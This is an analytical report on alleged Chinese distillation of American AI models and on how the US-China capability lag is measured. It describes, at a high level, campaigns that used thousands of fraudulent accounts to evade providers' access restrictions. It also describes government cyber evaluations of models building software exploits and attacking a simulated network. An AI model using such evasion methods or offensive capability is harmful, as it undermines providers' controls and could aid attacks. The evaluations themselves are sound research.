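The student models all learned from R1, but the smallest solved far fewer of the harder problems. Even the largest owed much of its ability to earlier training. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas Alibaba had pre-trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion, about 4,500 times as many.

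Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold, though it calls the evidence patchy. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and the Shanghai AI company MiniMax combined, so distillation alone would probably not make up the difference. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

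*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American AI company Zyphra, is more sceptical. It argues that training on other models' answers mostly gives a new model a "cold start", and that the large gains come later, when the model learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. R1-Zero supports this view because it learned to reason without worked examples. But Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs, so the author has an interest in defending the practice.

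A cold start can still save a lot of compute. Under DeepSeek's GRPO method, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If it solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of 16 contains a right answer is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

If distilled examples raise its success rate to 5%, the chance is 56%. A small amount of distilled data could therefore make much more of the later training useful. R1-Zero is also imperfect evidence that a laboratory can do without such data, because DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not added them deliberately.

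### The companies' allegations

OpenAI has complained about Chinese distillation since early 2025. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported in February 2026 that others had tried to extract their models' abilities. Google described one case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

Anthropic gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 150,000, or less than 1%. All three evaded Anthropic's restrictions on access from China.

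In April, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he wrote that the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of American ones but sell for less. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he doubted their abilities would last as American defences improved.

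On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Shanghai company StepFun. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported counts totaling about 190 million exchanges, far more than the company had reported in February.

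| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no new count | – |

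The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily average was more than half of Alibaba's. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime, the face recognition company, of training on recorded conversations with Claude, but gives no count.

An exchange with Claude does not necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. In one case, engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police thought they were using DeepSeek but were using Claude. Z.ai used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

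Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by other companies, but it has not published the underlying records. SCSP is a Washington think tank that wants the United States to keep its technological lead. Its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns that such counts are allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it used its February report to argue for export controls on chips.

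Even so, Anthropic's account is specific enough that large-scale distillation is very likely. For example, Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. Ordinary customers may switch quickly too, but Anthropic also matched the timing of the traffic to MiniMax's public product plans.

### Is distillation the "critical core"?

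The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The campaigns' scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how good their models would have been without it. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American answers, and the agencies cite no such experiment.

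A rough calculation gives a sense of the amount of data. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's exchanges would come to

151 million × 7,700 ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens

This is 300 times what it takes to distil R1, so Alibaba had more than enough to make a difference in post-training. But Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3, an earlier model, on about 36 trillion tokens. Even if every token from Claude had been usable, the total would be only about 3% of that. Claude's answers could have been important in the later stages of training, but their volume doesn't show that the companies depended on them.

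The advisory's evidence is mostly lists of American models and the abilities each company sought to copy. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of those models came out after R1 first appeared in January 2025.

DeepSeek kept updating both models, so a later version might explain the discrepancy. The table compares the release dates.

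| American model on the list | Release | First R1 or V3 version released afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews (Pro and Flash) | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
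| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 5 and 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not the names of any OpenAI models. The agencies probably meant small versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

Later versions of R1 and V3 resolve only part of the problem. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews for its spring updates. R1-0528 came out six days after Claude Sonnet 4, which was hardly enough time to collect that model's answers and train on them, though V3.1 could have used them. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, when the agencies' stated period ends. The most charitable reading is that "R1 and V3" means the whole family up to V3.2 and that the end date is wrong.

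Of the clearly named models on the advisory's list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough to have contributed to the original R1's success, and neither was trained to reason at length. The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 roughly matched. DeepSeek may have used o1 without the agencies finding out or saying so, but the advisory provides no evidence that R1's reasoning came from an American model. The agencies also call V3's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out distilled data, although DeepSeek never presented that figure as the full cost of development.

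The list for Moonshot also has weaknesses. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so Moonshot didn't need secret access to it. The agencies also claim that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's own report, published two days later, mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may have had other information about Moonshot, but Anthropic's report doesn't confirm their claim.

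These errors and gaps make the advisory weak evidence for how any particular model got its abilities. They don't show that the campaigns were invented, since Anthropic has separately accused five of the six companies.

### China's reply and the law

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. It called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July, it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. Moonshot has denied the allegations against it.

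The American complaint is mainly about permission, not the technique itself, which is ordinary, as the ministry says. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, whereas DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to train on its outputs. The charge of double standards would be stronger if American companies had secretly distilled Chinese models whose owners prohibit it, but Chen and Li give no example of this.

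They also write that the advisory provides "no evidence". This is an exaggeration, because the agencies name specific models, periods and abilities. However, the agencies published no records that an outsider could use to check these claims.

Distillation is not illegal in itself. Using a service's answers against its terms is a breach of contract, and opening accounts under false pretences may itself break other laws. Copyright offers the American companies little protection, because US law requires a human author. In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects, the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert worries that talk of "distillation attacks" will make a common research method sound like a crime, and he cautions against rushing to restrict it.

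### How much of the gap distillation explains

The three agencies say that distillation is central to Chinese companies' strategy, and that it significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model. But *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that distillation is far from the main cause of Chinese progress, and that losing access to American models would not set the companies back very far.

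Lambert's view lies between these two. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he accepts that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster, but calls the likely effect of the campaigns in Anthropic's February report "very mixed". In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that the method matters most in fine-tuning and in the stage just before it, where it gives a model its first reasoning habits. He thinks DeepSeek and others used too few samples in reinforcement learning for more than an experiment or a first step.

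That judgement may be right about the campaigns in the February report, but it fits the September figures less well. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 exchanges to over 12 million in two weeks, and Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of Qwen. Anthropic also reports that distillation produced significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Anthropic has a strong interest in that conclusion, and its report doesn't include the experiments.

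Alibaba's position at the top of Anthropic's table also suggests that large companies, and not only small laboratories, want Claude's answers. The June 2026 essay *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from Interconnected, argued that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while large technology groups can use data from their other businesses. A large group may still depend on distillation less than a start-up does.

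The timing of Chinese progress is a better reason to doubt that distillation was its main cause. SCSP estimates the gap from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so the gap widened during roughly the first year of the alleged distillation. The gap might have widened further without distillation, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. SCSP credits Chinese companies with real engineering gains and says that benchmark data can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

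tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that Chinese developers also benefit from other American resources, such as smuggled chips, purchased training environments and the use of American models in their research. They call the influence of distillation "plausibly significant". An estimate that attributes all American help to distillation will therefore make it look too important. On present evidence, distillation is one factor among several, though it may be a large one for some companies and some abilities, especially coding and long tasks.

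### Z.ai's late model

If distillation is essential, Chinese laboratories should struggle when American companies make it harder. By late 2026, Anthropic had strengthened its detection systems and changed Claude to summarise its internal reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful for training. Z.ai then missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters.

*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Reuters' reporting on the delay. Two people said that Z.ai had fallen behind, and one partly blamed tougher safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too. Moonshot had started distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy.

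The delay is some evidence that access to American models' answers saves Chinese laboratories time, but it may have had other causes. Only one anonymous person linked Z.ai's delay to the safeguards, and that person called them a partial cause. Large models often run late for ordinary technical reasons. Z.ai had also begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, and moving a training system to different hardware can take months. A US rule on overseas computing, in force since 19 November, may delay the model further, perhaps into 2027, which would make the causes even harder to separate.

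The safeguards also did not cut off the supply of American models' answers. Moonshot found other American models to learn from, and Z.ai could presumably do the same. The companies may also have kept millions of answers from earlier campaigns. A laboratory without any such answers might do much worse than Z.ai, or it might pay human experts to write examples, as American laboratories already do. The developer at Zyphra thinks that China has plenty of suitable experts and that its laboratories prefer distillation mainly because it is cheaper.

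GLM-5.5's performance will be more informative than its release date. If the model arrives late but is as strong as earlier progress would suggest, distillation probably saves Z.ai time and money rather than supplying abilities it can't develop itself. A weak model would be harder to interpret, because the new chips could also be the cause.

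## Measuring how far Chinese models are behind

How strong a Chinese model appears depends heavily on the test. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Chow wrote in the South China Morning Post that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). Alibaba owns the newspaper, and its own new model was part of the evidence. The next day, British and American government testers reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. The two reports don't contradict each other, because they rest on different tests.

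### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, explains its method unusually well. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and with the small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Field | Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
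|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real programs | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | Solve olympiad and doctoral-level problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
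| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a visual puzzle | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition problems | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition problems | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Solve competition problems | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
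| | *Overall score* | | *1260* | *999* | *749* | *800* |

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is about one problem. On the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, however, V4 was 33 to 39 percentage points behind. (CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the puzzles.)

Developers could not simply have trained on the answers to PortBench or ARC-AGI-2. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, and it used a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks a few outside organisations may have seen. DeepSeek's own technical report, based on different tests, puts V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

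### From test results to odds

To combine the results into one number, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

Under this logistic function, a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI fitted all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best matched the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of them older. Models tested on different benchmarks can therefore appear on the same scale.

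The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = e^(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)

When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI scales the scores so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are better by a factor of

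10^(460/400) ≈ 14

CAISI's report on V4 uses a rounder rule, that the odds triple with every 200 points, which gives about 12. Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the factor could be from about 11 to 18.

Fourteen times the odds does not mean fourteen times as many solved tasks:

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
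| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

If V4 had a 10% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 90% chance in the other half, it would solve 50% of the tasks overall and GPT-5.5 would solve about 80%. These figures are close to the actual results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

On FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, V4 was only five to seven points behind, a smaller gap than a factor of 14 would suggest. The formula assumes that every test measures the same general ability, but V4 is much stronger in some fields than in others, so its overall score depends on how CAISI weights the fields. CAISI weights all five equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. Other weightings would be just as defensible.

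### From a score to eight months

CAISI measured the lag by finding when the best American model was at V4's level. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, performed about as well as V4 did in April 2026, so V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI also fitted a straight line to each country's record-setting models, and the American line is roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

GPT-5.5's score hardly affects this result. If it had scored 1500 instead of 1260, V4 would still have been level with GPT-5 and eight months behind, but the gap in ability would have been much larger. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in points grows, or the reverse.

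American scores rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the margin of error on V4's score equals only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters far more, since V4 appears to be two months behind on DeepSeek's selection and eight months behind on CAISI's.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI found a smaller lag two months later, when it tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber tasks, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had claimed a higher level for the model's coding ability, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

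The table shows some of the scores, in per cent. Mythos Preview is a powerful Anthropic model that the company announced in April 2026.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on software) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
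| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Opus 4.8 on the public science and mathematics tests in the table but scored 19 points lower on PortBench. An earlier Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, had shown a similar pattern. In November 2025, CAISI found that it beat GPT-5 on SMT 2025, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

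The fall in the overall lag from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 on PortBench. CAISI also left ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, out of the July evaluation, so the two lags are based on different sets of tasks.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 did much better in the public rankings. It came third on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When Moonshot announced K3, Sol had been out for a week and Fable 5 for five weeks. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

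Moonshot's own results also looked impressive, but Moonshot chose the benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twelve of the 35 tested vision and another twelve tested work as an agent. The set included no hacking tests and little advanced mathematics.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the US government's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), used two tasks. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is being able to run any code on the target, whereas the best models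 did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The second task was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, which would keep a human expert busy for about 20 hours. The results of this test were:

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most cyber-capable American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts for the best |

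K3's single success matters for safety because it shows that an open-weight model can attack a small, poorly defended network without help. However, the simulation was easier than most real attacks because it had no active defenders and the testers had built in a way through.

These results are good evidence that K3 was behind in hacking, but they can't show how far behind it was overall. The testers ran only a few cyber evaluations because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, whose weights were not yet public. K3's combined cyber score comes entirely from ExploitBench. Scores on that benchmark also vary between runs. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% rather than 24%.

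scaling01 estimated K3's lag on two indexes. The first is the one from Artificial Analysis, and the second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses a version of item response theory. Epoch AI's formula also gives each benchmark a slope, which shows how sharply scores on it rise with ability.

| Method | Artificial Analysis | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
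| Comparison of fitted trends | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

One reason for the difference is that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. According to scaling01, the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability. The ECI includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems on which K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. However, K3's ECI score of 155.5 was preliminary, and its 90% confidence interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2.

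Each of these lags is the time between K3 and an earlier American model that was as good. Estimating how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level requires a forecast. Based on the ECI trend, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it.

### What "2.7%" means

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. The Stanford AI Index's figure of 2.7% for March 2026 comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. The percentage follows from

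(1,503 − 1,464) / 1,464 = 39 / 1,464 ≈ 2.7%

The percentage gap depends on Arena's zero point, which is arbitrary. Only differences between scores affect the predicted votes, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any prediction. The gap would then be 39 / 2,464, or 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 8.4%.

The 39 points do have a meaning. Arena's scale, like CAISI's, makes 400 points equal to ten times the odds, in this case the odds of winning a vote. The leading model's expected share of the votes is

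1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

Users would therefore prefer Opus 4.6 in about 56 of every 100 comparisons with the ByteDance model. This small lead measures popularity, so it can't be compared directly with CAISI's 460 points, which are based on the odds of solving hard tasks. Many of the users' questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, and voters may choose the answer with the more pleasant style.

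The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences in benchmark scores, which use a different unit from the 2.7%, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the gap has shrunk.

Other percentages have followed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". Stanford's figure for March was already lower than both supposed records. A percentage is useful for tracking one index over time if that index has a meaningful zero, but a series that mixes different indexes is worthless.

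### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI measures the lag over a longer period, starting in 2023. For each day, it counts the time since the leading American model's ECI score was last no higher than the best Chinese model's score that day, treating scores within one point as equal. It found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

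Epoch AI's later figure compares open-weight models with closed ones instead. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight ECI points from January to May 2026.

Part of the reason for the shorter lag is a more generous rule. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. In other words, it had caught up unless it was clearly worse. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also finds that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, a gap of eight points would be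 worth

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

In early 2026, comparing open models with closed ones was close to comparing China with the United States. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max at 150.2. The two comparisons differed much more in earlier years. From January 2023 to October 2025, open models were three months behind closed ones on average, probably in part because Meta's American Llama models were among the best open models for much of that time.

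### After the autumn releases

American companies released several stronger models in October and November 2026. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on the ECI, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and just behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These scores can shift by a point or two as Epoch AI adds results. For example, Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

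A rough calculation shows how much such releases affect the estimated lag. K3's preliminary score was about 10.5 points below Gemini 4 Argon's, or nine months of progress at 14 points a year. K3 had roughly matched GPT-5.3 Codex, an American model from early February, which put it eight and a half months behind on 23 October. The same comparison in July had given about five months. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Alibaba and Moonshot both released new models in November, so the true lag at the end of that month was probably shorter than this calculation suggests.

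Estimates for hacking are broadly similar. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached in March or April. In July, CAISI had matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with a model from February. If the two methods are comparable, the best open-weight model advanced about as far between June and October as American models had in two months.

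The newest broad test is GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and software, which SemiAnalysis launched on 1 November. As of 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic held the top four places, and Google held the next two with 10.9% and 10.1%. Every Chinese model must therefore have scored 10.1% or less, at most about half of Astra's score. GDPx is too new to show how many months behind the Chinese models are.

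On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, partly because of limits on chips. This figure is a warning about the future, not a test result. Overall, the autumn evidence suggests a lag of roughly six to nine months on broad or difficult tests, and less on popular coding benchmarks.

The current gap may not last. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A leading laboratory makes an advance, such as models that reason at length, and the others then learn to copy it. They find that in each new era, open models have taken half as long to catch up as in the previous one. But they count only three eras, and so only two halvings, and they chose the benchmarks partly by "personal taste". The pattern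 is plausible but not a firm basis for a forecast.

### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the main estimates.

| Source | Models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–25 | ECI | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, two tests not public | 8 months |
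| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four fields, one private test | 6 months; 4 in cyber |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 2.9 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 6.1 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Public test scores probably overstate the ability of Chinese models, because developers can train on the published questions or similar ones to raise scores. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder at the public ones. CAISI's results for V4 are consistent with this, but privacy can't be the whole explanation, because V4 did as badly on hacking puzzles that CAISI describes as a public benchmark as it did on the private tests. V4 may be weak at long or unfamiliar tasks, which the private tests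 happen to contain. To separate the two explanations, CAISI would need private and public versions of the same kind of test.

Outsiders can't check private tests. CAISI has published only a short description of PortBench, so nobody else can look for errors in its tasks or repeat the test on a newer model. The test conditions also differ between Chinese and American models. CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, but it has to send its questions to American models over cloud services. In principle, American developers could see the questions, although there is no evidence that any of them have done so.

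Test settings matter too. On agent tasks, CAISI limits the number of tokens a model may use. It counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and all input, including text the model rereads, at a further 2%. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and processes ten million in total because it keeps rereading its notes. Its weighted use is

200,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 492,000

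This is just under the 500,000-token limit for SWE-Bench Verified. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer would run out, and scaling01 judges that K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests in July, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which can block hacking requests, so its figures compare what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get from them. Kan and colleagues left the safeguards on in their main GDPx ranking, which lowered the scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer who wants help with security research may find the Chinese models closer to the American ones than CAISI's results imply.

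Unreleased models, by contrast, make the lag look shorter than it is. Every lag in the table starts from an American model's announcement, but Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment from the spring, puts the lag below two months without Mythos and at about six months with it. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, but scaling01 thinks that American ones spend longer on safety testing and that this could add about a month to the true lag.

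None of these lags is adjusted for price. When CAISI looked for an American model similar to V4 in ability and price, only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. A customer who can easily check the answers could spend such savings on a second attempt. If a model costs half as much as its rival and succeeds 50% of the time, two attempts cost the same as one with the rival and raise the chance of success to 75%, provided the attempts are independent. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar argument from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which found Chinese models four months behind but much cheaper. Mozilla has long promoted open-source software, so it has a stake in this debate.

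### Is CAISI politically biased?

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, and its first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, came with a political message. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The Decoder's article on the V4 evaluation, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one.

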